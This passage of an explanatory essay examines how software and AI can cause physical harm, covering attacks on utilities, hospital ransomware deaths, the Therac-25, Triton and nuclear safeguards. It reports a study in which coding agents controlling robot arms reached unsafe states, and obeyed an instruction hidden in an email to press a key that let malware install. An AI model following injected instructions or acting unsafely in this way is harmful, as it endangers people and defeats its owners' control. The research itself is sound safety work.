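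Help Net Security counts attacks in at least seven states over six months, with flooding and loss of pressure. *UK Power Plant Disabled for Four Days by Iran-Linked Hackers* (Paganini, 2026) puts the number of states at 12. Some towns told residents to boil their water as a precaution. Water pressure normally keeps dirty groundwater from seeping into cracked pipes, so a purely digital attack that lowers the pressure could make people ill.

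In the same month, hackers shut down a British power plant for four days. The government called it a small-scale generator and denied that the wider energy system was ever at risk, according to The Irish Times' *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant* (2026). SecurityWeek points out that most coverage relies on a single newspaper, the Telegraph, and that official sources have released almost no information.

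Help Net Security's *US agencies warn of AI-powered attacks on Siemens industrial controllers* reports that security researchers suspect CyberAv3ngers, a group linked to Iran, of carrying out the Minnesota attacks. Investigators have not confirmed this. No one has publicly attributed the water attacks or the British shutdown to AI. Sabin notes that the AI-written programs target a type of device that played a key role in the water attacks, but this doesn't show that anyone used AI in them.

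An earlier attack in Poland had a similar outcome. In December 2025 intruders stopped a steam turbine and a water treatment system at a plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people. They got in through a private mobile network whose settings let any connected device communicate with any other. The operators reacted quickly, and the heating stayed on. Losing heat in a Polish December could have endangered frail people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) calls the campaign the first purely destructive cyberattack on the country's energy sector.

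There is good evidence of AI use in some of these cases, but no public evidence of it in any case that had a physical effect.

| Case | Physical effect | Public evidence of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Polish heat and power plant, December 2025 | turbine stopped briefly | none |
| Monterrey water utility, early 2026 | none | strong: the attacker's own files |
| Israeli food producer, 2026 | wrecked compressors | none |
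| US water utilities, 2026 | stopped pumps and treatment, low pressure, flooding | none |
| British power plant, July 2026 | four-day shutdown | none |
| Siemens controllers in the US, August 2026 | none reported | the assessment of five US agencies |

The right-hand column depends on what investigators happen to find. A program written by AI looks much like one written by a person, and the evidence from Monterrey is strong only because Gambit obtained the attacker's files. AI quite possibly had some part in one of the destructive attacks. Even if it did, it might have made little difference, since attackers were getting into badly protected waterworks before these models existed.

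### What the tests can show about a defended plant

A model that completes a cyber range has shown that it can carry out each step under those conditions. Failure is much weaker evidence that a model can't, because a newer version, or the same one with a bigger budget or an expert's help, might have succeeded. Laboratory tests understate the danger in this respect, but they overstate it when they leave out defenders.

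*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested AI attackers on simulated networks with and without a defender. Without one, the attackers succeeded in 41% to 100% of cases, depending on the network. With an AI defender running on Claude Opus 4.6, the attacker took over none of the 15 computers in a simulated military network in 48 minutes. In a simulated company network, the defender cut the number of captured computers by 45% and tripled the time the attacker needed. These were not industrial networks, but the results suggest that an attacker's score on an undefended network is a poor guide to its success against a defender.

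A newer and stronger model showed a similar limit. The testing company Irregular gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a set of short challenges. It succeeded every time at simulated network attacks but only 52% of the time at evading detection, compared with 51% for its predecessor. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its attacks did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Evading detection matters much more in a monitored plant than on an unmonitored test range.

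Many real plants, however, are closer to the undefended range. In SC Media's *Unspecified actors making AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure*, John Watters, who runs a security company, says that a typical Midwestern water utility has one IT person, who looks after everything from email to the treatment plant's controllers. Watters has a commercial interest in this claim, but official figures support it. Hammer reports that more than 70% of the US water systems the Environmental Protection Agency had inspected since September 2023 were breaking basic cybersecurity rules. AI tools that write attack programs cheaply are likely to matter most at utilities like these.

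No one has yet tested the last step, from a disturbed process to an injured person, on a range or in a laboratory. In Minnesota and Poland, operators who could run the equipment by hand kept the harm small. A small waterworks is fairly simple to run that way. A refinery or a large chemical plant is harder to break into, but it has less margin for error and its staff depend more on automatic safety systems. The good outcomes at waterworks are therefore not strong evidence about what would happen if someone got control of a more dangerous process.

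### When the owner hands over the machine

If a machine's owner connects an AI system to it on purpose, the AI system doesn't need to break in. The system then includes the machine, so it is no longer software-only, even if the model is the same one that answers questions in a chat window.

In *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, Sun and Zhang (2026) gave control of a robot arm to coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs. The agents had never trained on that arm. They could see through a camera, and they wrote the code that moved the joints. Most of the tests were in simulation, with 36 tasks in settings such as an office and a laboratory. In some tasks, the user made an innocent request that the scene made dangerous, such as wiping a power strip when the only cloth was wet. In others, the user wanted harm, or an outsider had hidden instructions in an email that the agent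 read while it worked.

Between 72% and 94% of attempts ended in an unsafe state, depending on the model and how much reasoning it did. No agent refused or asked for confirmation, and the remaining attempts failed because the agent couldn't manage the task. GPT-6 Astra reached an unsafe state in 72% of attempts with little reasoning and 94% with a lot, probably because more reasoning made it better at finishing tasks.

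These figures are not injury rates, because "unsafe" includes offensive drawings and altered settings as well as fire and electrical hazards, and Sun and Zhang chose tasks that were risky. They also ran five tasks once each on a real robot arm. In two of these, the agent drew a Nazi flag and wrote profanity on a whiteboard. This hurt nobody, but it showed that the behaviour carries over from the simulator to hardware.

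In one of the simulated tasks, an attacker tries to use a machine to compromise a computer, the reverse of the usual direction. An email contains a hidden instruction for the agent to press the Enter key on a physical keyboard while the computer beside it is waiting for permission to install malicious software. Requiring a human keystroke offers little protection when the software controls a machine that can press keys.

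RAND raises the possibility that there will be millions of such robots, each needing only a software update to carry out a hostile AI's aims. It also expects robots to do more good than harm in most settings, and thinks existing safety practices for computer-controlled machinery could reduce the danger if owners apply them properly.

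## Can people die because software stops a service?

Like the waterworks operators in Minnesota, hospital staff can work manually when their computers fail. They write notes on paper and carry results between wards, but this is slower, and some patients can't wait. A London hospital group has found that one such delay contributed to a patient's death. A large US study suggests that patients are more likely to die in a hospital when criminals lock its computers.

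### Harm by deprivation

Harm by deprivation occurs when a test result, ambulance or treatment that someone needs comes late or not at all. The patient's illness causes the damage, which the software is no longer helping to prevent. This can happen without any machine moving or anyone following bad advice.

The harm therefore depends on who is waiting and for how long. Delaying a thousand routine cholesterol results by a week will probably hurt nobody, but delaying a single result by an hour could kill someone who is bleeding internally.

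An attack on machinery can also do harm by stopping a service. On 2 November 2026, a cyberattack on a refrigeration supplier affected the control systems of cold rooms at three sites of France's national blood service, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Cyber incident at blood service highlights importance of cybersecurity in healthcare* (2026). If a cold room fails, patients elsewhere could later go without blood, even though the failure doesn't endanger the people near it.

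### The attack on Synnovis

Synnovis provides blood tests and transfusion services to hospitals and family doctors in south-east London. On 3 June 2024, Qilin, a Russian criminal group, infected its computers with ransomware. Blood testing immediately fell to 10% of its usual level, according to Claims Journal's *NHS Cyberattack in UK Inflicted Long-Term Harm on Patient Health* (2025), and the attack disrupted treatment for some dialysis patients.

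Digital Health's *Thousands of appointments postponed since Synnovis cyber attack* (2024) reported that in the second week of the laboratory disruption, the two worst-affected hospital groups postponed 320 planned procedures, including 111 cancer treatments, and 46 donated organs went to other hospitals. Because staff could not match blood types as usual, they gave many patients blood from universal donors. This ran down stocks across England until several hospitals were close to reserving transfusions for the most critical patients. By late September, the two groups had postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 procedures, according to unvalidated figures in NHS England's *Update on cyber incident* (2024).

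Most postponed appointments don't injure anyone, so the number of patients harmed is much smaller. It is also less certain, and three counts disagree:

| Date of count | Severe harm | Moderate harm | Low harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 0 | 5 | 114 |
| January 2025 | 2 | 11 | more than 120 |
| June 2025 | 1 | 14 | 155 |

Digital Health's *Synnovis attack led to at least five cases of ‘moderate’ patient harm* (2024) gives the local health authority's November figures. At that time, 91 incidents were still under review. Bloomberg obtained the January figures, and Claims Journal republished them. HSJ, a health service trade magazine, could not tell whether the increase reflected new cases or an error in the original count. Patient Safety Learning's *Nearly 200 patients harmed in major cyber attack* gives the June figures, which managers drew from nearly 600 incidents.

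All three counts may be too low. Saif Abed, a former NHS doctor, points out that a delay in treatment can cause harm months or years later, when the harm is hard to link to the attack. Few other health services have published comparable figures. After a similar attack on Ireland's hospitals in 2021, Irish health executives had no figures for specific harms.

In 2025 King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust announced that a patient had died unexpectedly during the attack. Its investigation identified several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result, according to The Record's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death, says Britain's NHS*. The trust did not disclose the others, to protect the patient's confidentiality. Claims Journal calls this the first known case in which health officials publicly confirmed that a cyberattack had caused or contributed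 to a death.

This is good evidence of a complete chain from encrypted files to a late result to a patient's death. It doesn't settle whether the patient would have lived if the result had come on time, because the trust has not said.

That gap may soon matter in court. *Police arrest Qilin ransomware suspect on holiday* (Cluley, 2026) reports that in October 2026 German police were holding a 28-year-old Russian whom they suspect of being a key member of Qilin, and that detectives have linked him to the Synnovis attack. *Először felelhet egy hacker emberölés miatt* (Infostart, 2026), citing the BBC, reports that British police are considering whether to investigate the death as a homicide.

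### What German prosecutors concluded about Düsseldorf

In September 2020, ransomware disabled the servers of Düsseldorf's University Hospital. An ambulance carrying a 78-year-old woman with an aortic aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in the body's main artery, had to take her to a hospital further away, and she died. Many news outlets reported her death as the first from a cyberattack. German prosecutors investigated it and considered charging the hackers with negligent homicide.

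Investigators consulted doctors, ordered an autopsy and reconstructed the events minute by minute. Markus Hartmann, the chief public prosecutor in Cologne, concluded that the patient was so ill when the ambulance collected her that she would have died at either hospital. "The delay was of no relevance to the final outcome," he told Wired, as quoted in *On That Dusseldorf Hospital Ransomware Attack and the Resultant Death* (Schneier, 2020). The correction got much less attention than the original story. *Fact check* (Pressman, 2020) noted that Microsoft had just cited the death in a blog post about the dangers of cyberattacks.

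The London trust investigated what had contributed to the death, which is the right question for a hospital that wants to improve its care. Hartmann investigated whether the woman would have died anyway. According to the Wired article, a prosecutor only has to prove that the victim died earlier because of the attack, even by a few hours. But even that is hard to prove for a single patient who was already gravely ill.

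In an Alabama lawsuit, a mother alleged that her baby died because a ransomware attack in 2019 kept doctors from seeing fetal monitoring results, which showed that the baby was in distress. The hospital settled, so the court did not decide whether the attack caused the death.

### Death rates at attacked US hospitals

Comparing thousands of patients avoids having to decide what would have happened to any one of them. Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) did this in *Hacked to Pieces?*, using insurance records from Medicare, the US public programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. In an earlier draft with the same title, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay describe compiling a list of ransomware attacks on US healthcare providers from 2016 to 2021. Of these attacks, 74 hit a total of 163 hospitals.

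The researchers used an event study, which lines up the attacks by the week of discovery and compares the weeks before and after. They compared the attacked hospitals with others in the same state but outside the local area, because the nearest hospitals take in diverted patients and so are affected too. As a check, they also compared the attacked hospitals with others attacked at least five weeks later. Attacked hospitals were larger than average, but nothing about a hospital predicted the week of its attack, so the timing was close to random.

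Hospitals hit by ransomware treated 17% to 24% fewer patients in the first week of an attack and recovered within three weeks, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). The draft also reports that 26% fewer emergency patients arrived by ambulance and that revenue from medical imaging fell by 44%.

To measure deaths, the researchers focused on patients who were already in hospital when the attack began. These patients were admitted before anyone knew about the attack, so it did not affect which hospital they went to. It does affect where later patients go, because a hospital without working scanners sends many ambulances elsewhere. In the draft, the share of new patients with heart attacks, strokes or sepsis fell by 1.7 percentage points. If the sickest patients go to other hospitals, the death rate among new arrivals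 could fall even if care gets worse.

These patients differ from others in one respect. Long stays are more likely than short ones to overlap with any given date, and patients who stay longer tend to be sicker. The researchers therefore calculated

effect = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) − (*C*₁ − *C*₀),

where *A* is the death rate at attacked hospitals and *C* is the rate at comparison hospitals. The subscript 1 marks patients who were in hospital on the day of discovery, and 0 marks those who had arrived in the previous five weeks and already left. At the comparison hospitals, where there was no attack, the first group's death rate was 2.77 percentage points higher. At the attacked hospitals the gap was 3.95 points, so the attack accounts for the remaining 1.18.

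Adjusting for age, illness and type of care raises the estimated increase in the death rate slightly, to 1.27 percentage points, according to the appendix by Neprash and colleagues. The average death rate in the sample was 3.7%, so this is an increase of about 34%, or 13 more deaths for every 1,000 patients in hospital when an attack began. The standard error of 0.44 gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4 to 2.1 points. When the comparison group is hospitals attacked later, the estimate is 1.40 points, or 38%.

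The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Without two large attacks that hit many hospitals at once, the main estimate falls to 1.15 points and its confidence interval just reaches zero. In the draft, which used less closely matched comparison hospitals, the estimate was only 0.77 points, with a P-value of 0.07, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time.

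McGlave and colleagues also found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital, a measure that seems to include deaths in hospital. Some patients may therefore have died days or weeks earlier than they otherwise would have, or in hospital instead of at home. Or the 30-day figures may be too noisy to show a real increase. An earlier death is still a serious harm, but this result is a reason not to assume that all 13 deaths per 1,000 were of people who would otherwise have recovered.

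### Which patients were most affected

In the draft, deaths rose most at hospitals where the attack was severe enough to divert ambulances or delay planned care. The increase there was between 1.3 and 1.9 points, depending on the comparison group. The increase among Black patients across all the attacked hospitals was about 2.2 points. McGlave and colleagues connect this with earlier research in which Black patients fared worse than white patients when hospitals were under strain. These estimates are less reliable than the main result because they come from smaller groups and the older analysis.

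Neighbouring hospitals took in nearly all the emergency patients who would have gone to the attacked ones. *Hacked to Pieces?* found no significant rise in deaths among patients already in the neighbouring hospitals. The estimated rise for hospitals in the same region was 0.13 points, with a standard error of 0.15, so an increase as large as the one at the attacked hospitals is very unlikely.

Some emergency patients at nearby hospitals may still have been harmed. In *Ransomware Cyberattack Associated With Cardiac Arrest Incidence and Outcomes*, Pham, Loo and colleagues studied cardiac arrests at hospitals next to an attacked one. According to a summary in AllMind AI's *‘The Pitt’ shows an ER getting shut down by a cyberattack*, the odds of surviving without severe brain damage fell by nearly 90%. A single attack involves few cardiac arrests, so the true effect could be much smaller. The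 two results are compatible, because a crowded emergency department could delay a cardiac arrest patient's treatment by vital minutes without noticeably changing the death rate among patients already on the wards.

### Faulty updates and refused care

Software can stop a service even when nobody attacks it. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers, and hospitals in several countries postponed operations. The outage disrupted care much as ransomware does, but there is little evidence on how many patients it harmed. Most organisations recovered within days, while Synnovis took months to recover from ransomware.

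A working program can also deprive someone of care if an insurer uses its output to stop paying. In a lawsuit filed in Minnesota in November 2023, the estates of two patients who had died accused the insurer UnitedHealth of using an algorithm called nH Predict to cut short the care of elderly people recovering from illness or injury. The algorithm predicts how long a patient will need such care. UnitedHealth replied that the tool does not make coverage decisions. In February 2025 the judge dismissed several of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of good faith to continue, without deciding whether the algorithm had harmed anyone.

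### What part AI has played

The best evidence of deaths from interrupted services has little to do with AI. The Düsseldorf attack and all the attacks in the Medicare study happened before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and published accounts of the Synnovis attack don't mention AI. These cases show only how dangerous it is to interrupt a hospital's services.

Criminals have since begun to use AI for extortion. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that someone had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and had threatened to publish it. The same report described a seller with little technical skill who had used Claude to write ransomware and offered it to other criminals. Anthropic could see the conversations, so the report is direct evidence that criminals used Claude in these ways, but it is not evidence that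 any patient went without care. Publishing stolen records can humiliate patients without delaying their treatment, but ransomware can delay blood tests by encrypting the records a laboratory needs to operate.

AI could plausibly add more to the harm from stopped services than to the harm from attacks on industrial machinery. Wrecking a plant takes engineering knowledge, but a ransomware gang can delay a transfusion without any medical knowledge. It only has to break into an ordinary office network and lock the files, and AI models have quickly become better at breaking into networks. If the Medicare estimate holds, an attack on a hospital with 100 Medicare patients in its beds leads to about one more death there. A tool that made such attacks more frequent could therefore cause deaths even if it made them no more sophisticated.

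## What do safety interlocks stop, and when have they failed?

Many dangerous machines have interlocks that stop them from doing the wrong thing, though no interlock can make a late blood test arrive on time. Interlocks have kept faulty software from injuring patients, and one helped limit a cyberattack on a refinery to a harmless shutdown. They have also failed, most notoriously when a manufacturer relied on the same software to run a radiotherapy machine and to check it. Even a perfect interlock may not help when the people with the keys and codes believe something false.

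### Three kinds of interlock

In the imagined chemical plant, a sensor keeps valve 3 shut while anyone is in the drain area. How well such an interlock withstands faulty or hostile software depends on its design.

A mechanical or electrical interlock works independently of a machine's software. For example, opening the door of a microwave oven moves switches that cut the power, whatever the oven's program is doing. To bypass the switches, someone has to tamper with the oven itself.

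A software interlock is a check inside a program, such as a line of code that keeps a motor from starting while a guard is open. It costs very little to add and can take many conditions into account. But it can fail along with the rest of the program, and anyone who can rewrite the program can remove it.

A human-operated interlock blocks an action until one or more people deliberately allow it, such as by turning a key or entering a code. Booz Allen's testers used one when they required AI models to pause for approval before moving anything. This kind of interlock offers real protection only if the person can tell when to refuse.

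Many devices combine hardware and software interlocks. Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, writes that where engineers still install hardware backups, software often controls them. A key switch protects no better than a software interlock if a program determines whether the key has turned. A useful test is to assume that the software does the worst thing it can, and then ask whether the dangerous action could still happen.

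An interlock also needs a safe state to hold the machine in. A radiotherapy machine is safe with its beam off, but a ventilator that stops can kill its patient. Interlocks therefore do little to prevent harm from interrupted services.

### The Therac-25

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened from lawsuits and the files of US and Canadian regulators. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had installed only eleven of the machines.

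The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with an electron beam and deeper ones with X-rays, which it produced by firing the electrons at a target. X-ray treatment needed about 100 times as much beam current because a cone-shaped filter absorbed most of the output. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. It had three positions: one for electrons, with magnets that spread the beam; one for X-rays, with the target and filter; and one with a mirror that let staff line up the patient using ordinary light. The great danger was that the machine would fire the high-current beam with the turntable in the wrong position.

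An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks against this. AECL left some of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software checks instead.

In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray, noticed her mistake and changed it to "e" for electrons. She finished the correction within eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets. One part of the program didn't detect the change and left the beam set for X-rays, while another detected it and moved the turntable to the electron position. Apparently nothing in the software compared the two settings. The patient was prescribed 180 rads, a unit of radiation dose, but later simulations suggested he received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second. He died five months later. In April the same operator made the same quick correction for another patient, who died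 three weeks after his overdose.

At Yakima, Washington, in January 1987, the software had a check for the turntable but skipped it. While staff set up a treatment, the program repeatedly added 1 to a counter, and it checked the turntable only if the counter was not at zero. The counter could go no higher than 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. An operator happened to press the "set" button when it was at zero, and the beam came on with the mirror in its path. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. He already had terminal cancer, and he died in April from complications of the overdose.

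The other three patients were injured in earlier accidents whose exact causes remain unknown. One lost a breast and the use of her arm. Another died of her cancer but would otherwise have needed a hip replacement. The third had scarring and a minor disability.

The best evidence that hardware interlocks would have made a difference comes from the Therac-20. After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiotherapy centre in Chicago, found that its software had the same editing error that had killed two people on the Therac-25. Whenever a new class of students started at the centre, their many odd corrections at the keyboard led the machine to blow fuses and trip breakers, sometimes three times a week. The protective circuits stopped the beam from coming on, so nobody was hurt.

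### Why the operator did not stop it

The Therac-25 also had a safeguard that relied on its operator. Many types of fault paused treatment, which resumed only if the operator pressed "P" for "proceed". At Tyler, the operator pressed it while the patient was trying to get off the table, and the beam hit the patient a second time.

She had little reason not to. The screen showed a dose of 6 units of radiation instead of the 202 she had requested, because the overdose had overwhelmed the chambers that measured it. The only error message was "Malfunction 54", which her manual did not explain. Harmless faults were common, and a therapist at another clinic counted about 40 on some days. The video monitor for watching the patient was unplugged that day, and the intercom was broken. Leveson argues that it is unrealistic to expect operators to catch errors that the designers have given them no way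 to see.

Some of the false reassurance came from calculations. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without explaining where the number came from. After the second accident, AECL changed a switch on the turntable and claimed that safety had improved at least 100,000-fold. Yakima's physicist later gave this claim as the reason staff there had not suspected the machine when their first patient was burned.

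AECL eventually added a circuit that shuts the beam off after one abnormal pulse, independently of the software, and a hardware interlock on the turntable. A US Food and Drug Administration official said the agency could not be certain that AECL had found every dangerous software error, but was confident that the new safety features would prevent a catastrophe. The main advantage of an independent interlock is that it can protect patients from errors nobody has found yet.

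### The Triton attack

Unlike the Therac-25 accidents, which involved no attacker, the August 2017 incident at a Saudi petrochemical refinery was deliberate. Intruders used malware called Triton to attack the plant's safety instrumented system, a separate controller that acts as an interlock by shutting down an industrial process when it leaves safe limits. *Triton (2017)*, a summary from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre CCDCOE, calls this the first attack on this kind of device.

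*Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on a refinery's safety system. The intruders were in the refinery's office network for at least a year before they reached the safety system. Their malware imitated the manufacturer's own software and used a previously unknown flaw to gain full control of a safety controller. It could then have rewritten the controller's program so that the plant kept running in a dangerous state. That change alone would have injured nobody, because the process would also have had to go outside its safe limits, by chance or because the attackers pushed it there.

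During the Triton attack, a check of the controller's code failed, and the safety system shut the plant down. MITRE's *Triton Safety Instrumented System Attack* attributes the shutdown to a fault in the malware, and CCDCOE agrees that the attackers didn't intend it. The plant was idle for more than a week but had no physical damage.

The safe outcome thus depended on both the attackers' mistake and the design of the controllers. The controllers were designed to stop when they detected invalid code, so the mistake caused a shutdown instead of silently disabling the safety system. But the refinery's defences had already failed. Jeffries and colleagues report that the owner had not properly separated the safety network from the rest of the plant and had left the controllers open to reprogramming. The people who maintained the safety system did not at first recognise an attack, and the owner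 called in security specialists only after repeated failures. Researchers have since confirmed in test environments that the malware can work as intended, so a version without the fault might well have succeeded.

A safety instrumented system is usually a software interlock that runs on separate hardware. This separation protects against errors in the main control software, but not against an intruder who can reach both systems. Jeffries and colleagues therefore recommend some layers of protection that no one can reprogram by sending a message, such as pressure relief valves, walls to contain spilled chemicals and safety logic built from electrical relays.

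### The safeguards on a nuclear weapon

Nuclear weapons have some of the most elaborate interlocks of any machine. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* sets out the basic requirement that a weapon must always detonate on its target when the president authorises it and never detonate otherwise. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, calls the two halves of this requirement positive and negative control. They conflict because each extra lock makes an unauthorised explosion less likely but adds something that could fail after a genuine order.

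Public sources describe the American safeguards in outline. They are easiest to follow in roughly the order in which an attack would meet them.

**Authentication.** Only the president can order the use of US nuclear weapons. The officers who receive an order compare its codes with codes they keep locked up. A match indicates that the order came through the proper channel, but not that the president had good reasons for giving it.

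The **two-person rule** requires at least two people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon. Both must have passed a screening programme for reliability, and both must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. Launch crews work on the same principle, with two officers who turn their keys together. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2013) also bars anyone cleared to see secret information about how to bypass a weapon's safeguards from serving on a two-person team with access to a weapon. This is meant to keep people who know how to bypass the safeguards from having the opportunity to do it.

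A **permissive action link** is a lock in or attached to a nuclear weapon that blocks arming until someone enters the right code. It is meant to stop a thief, or a crew acting without orders, from using a weapon in their possession. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) describes such measures as intended to "prevent or delay" unauthorised use.

Inside the weapon, a barrier keeps stray electricity away from the parts that set off the explosion. Two gates in the firing system, called stronglinks, block the signals needed for a detonation. One opens only when it receives the intent signal, a particular pattern of long and short electrical pulses, and locks if it receives any other pattern. The weapon can't store the intent signal, so a person has to enter it.

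**The trajectory sensor.** The other stronglink opens only when sensors detect the weapon's intended flight. A missile's warhead, for example, should leave the atmosphere and re-enter it. A warhead in a storage bunker or a crashed lorry does not make that flight, so it stays inert. In a fire, components called weaklinks are designed to fail before the stronglinks do, which leaves the weapon unable to detonate.

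The US Department of Defense requires that, before a weapon receives its enabling and arming signals, the chance of a nuclear explosion be at most one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions. In an accident, the limit is one in a million. These are design requirements, and no country has enough weapons to check such small probabilities by experience. The department's directive defines "prevent" as minimising a possibility, without "absolute assurance".

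### What a network message can and cannot do

Some of these safeguards respond to information, which a message can carry. Others respond to people or to physical motion.

| Safeguard | What satisfies it | Can a network message satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | matching codes | only if the sender has the codes |
| Two-person rule | two qualified people on the spot | no |
| Permissive action link | the right code | it could supply the code, if the sender has it |
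| Intent signal | a pattern that a person enters | no |
| Trajectory sensor | the weapon's actual flight | no |

An AI system that broke into a military network and sent the word "launch" would not cause a launch, because the message would fail authentication without the correct codes. Even if the system stole the codes, people would still have to carry out the order. A US defence law for 2025 includes a policy statement that AI should not compromise the checking of orders or the need for human action to execute them.

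But the safeguards in the table are much less independent than they look. If a false order convinces a crew, they will turn their keys and enter the intent signal because that is their job, and the missile's flight will then satisfy the trajectory sensor. No message can satisfy the last two safeguards directly, but one that deceives the right people can cause both to be satisfied. Nearly all the protection against such a message comes from authentication.

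Even authentication offers no protection if the deception reaches the president, since the order that follows is genuine.

### Conventional and autonomous weapons

Conventional weapons generally have fewer barriers. Many shells and bombs have a fuze that works much like the trajectory sensor, arming only after it senses the forces of firing or release. The fuze keeps a shell from exploding in its crate but doesn't restrict who can fire it. Most conventional weapons need no code from a head of state, and a local commander can usually order their use. A remotely piloted drone receives the command to release a missile over a network, so the main safeguards are the encryption of the link and the judgement of the person at the controls.

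Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human approval. Activation is therefore the human-operated interlock, and it happens before anyone knows exactly what the weapon will attack. Later limits, such as a boundary on a map or a list of permitted targets, are typically software checks. If the same software also picks the targets, the design resembles the Therac-25's, with one program responsible both for the dangerous action and for preventing it. Fuel, range and ammunition limit the damage whatever the software does.

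Leveson and Turner warned in 1993 that software was replacing hardware interlocks in weapon systems, aircraft and nuclear power plants. Leveson wrote in 2017 that this was still often the case. Neither article gives figures, so it's hard to say how common the practice is in weapons.

### When two safeguards fail together

Safeguards that seem independent can share a weakness, which makes them more likely to fail together. Suppose a machine has two safeguards, and each fails once in every 100 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, both safeguards fail together once in every 10,000 times (100 × 100).

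A common-cause failure is a single fault that defeats several safeguards at once. Let *p* be the failure rate of each safeguard and *b* the share of its failures that come from a cause affecting both. Then

joint failure rate = *b* × *p* + ((1 − *b*) × *p*)².

The first term covers shared causes, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. With *p* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.05, the rate is 0.0005 + 0.00009 = 0.00059, or about 5.9 in 10,000. Although only 5% of failures have a shared cause, the two safeguards fail together almost six times as often as independent ones would. About 85% of those joint failures come from the shared cause.

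| Arrangement | Joint failures per 10,000 demands |
|---|---|
| Two independent safeguards | 1 |
| Two safeguards, 5% of failures shared | 5.9 |
| Three safeguards, 5% of failures shared by all | 5.0 |
| Two safeguards, 1% of failures shared | 2.0 |

Adding a third safeguard with the same weakness hardly helps. Cutting the share of failures common to the two existing safeguards from 5% to 1% makes them fail together about two-thirds less often.

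When two officers read the same false screen, the screen is a shared cause of this kind. The second officer is a good safeguard if the first is careless, disloyal or ill. But if the screen shows an attack that isn't happening, it misleads both of them, and a third officer reading it would add very little. They need a separate source of information, such as a different type of sensor or a phone call to someone who can look out of a window. At Tyler, a working video screen might have provided one.

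Deliberate attacks make the problem worse. The 5% in the example applies to accidents, where shared causes arise by chance, but an attacker can look for a shared cause and use it every time, as Stuxnet's creators did with their false readings.

Leveson is sceptical of calculations like these. She writes that in every software-related accident she had investigated or read about over 30 years, someone had used a probability estimate to persuade decision-makers that the accident could not occur. She prefers the approach of the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which allows only verifiable evidence, not predicted probabilities. Before the programme began in 1963, the navy lost a submarine every three years on average. In the next 54 years it lost none that the programme covered. Other things also improved over that period, so the programme may not account for the whole improvement.

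Her criticism is strong against anyone who claims to know that the shared fraction is 5%, but weaker against using the formula to see what happens if that fraction is wrong. AECL mistakenly left the shared cause out entirely, and the formula shows how misleading that can be.

### Unauthorised commands and misinformed people

Interlocks protect best against commands that nobody in authority intended, such as a faulty program's output, an intruder's message or an AI agent's unrequested action. These commands fail because the required key, code or physical condition is missing.

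Interlocks don't protect against a misinformed person with the proper authority, who can supply the key and the code. If a false alarm convinced a president that missiles were coming, the order to retaliate would be authentic, and every safeguard from the codes to the trajectory sensor could work as designed without stopping the launch. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) regards a ban on automated launches as the relatively easy part of the problem. He worries more that AI in sensors, intelligence work and planning will give leaders false confidence in what they think they know.

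Some interlocks do protect people from a well-meaning operator with bad information. The sensor at valve 3 keeps the valve shut even if the plant's manager is sure the drain area is empty, because it detects the danger directly and doesn't depend on anyone's permission. Engineers can build such a sensor when the harm is always unwanted. But a weapon is meant to do harm in some circumstances, and no sensor inside a warhead can detect whether the attack that prompted its launch really took place.

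## Does a human decision-maker still protect us when software supplies the information?

A human decision-maker sometimes still protects us. Officers have caught several false warnings of nuclear attack, usually because they could compare the computer's output with a source that did not share its error. But crews with less time and worse information have shot down an airliner and two friendly jets. Language models can now supply some of the information behind such decisions, and very little evidence shows how a leader in a crisis would treat their advice.

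### The NORAD false alarms

On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the US and Canadian headquarters that watches for missiles, indicated a large Soviet attack. American missile crews went on their highest alert, bomber crews boarded their planes, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. Meanwhile, officers checked the raw data from the early-warning satellites, which took about six minutes, and contacted the radar stations. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that neither source showed an attack, so the officers cancelled the alert.

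PBS attributes the alarm to a training tape that got into the live computer, while the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* attributes it to routine testing of an overloaded system. In both accounts, the sensors worked properly.

On 3 June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused another alarm, and bomber crews started their engines despite signs of an error. The number of incoming missiles shown on the screens jumped between 2, 0 and 200, which made the operators suspicious, according to The Black Vault, a website that publishes declassified documents.

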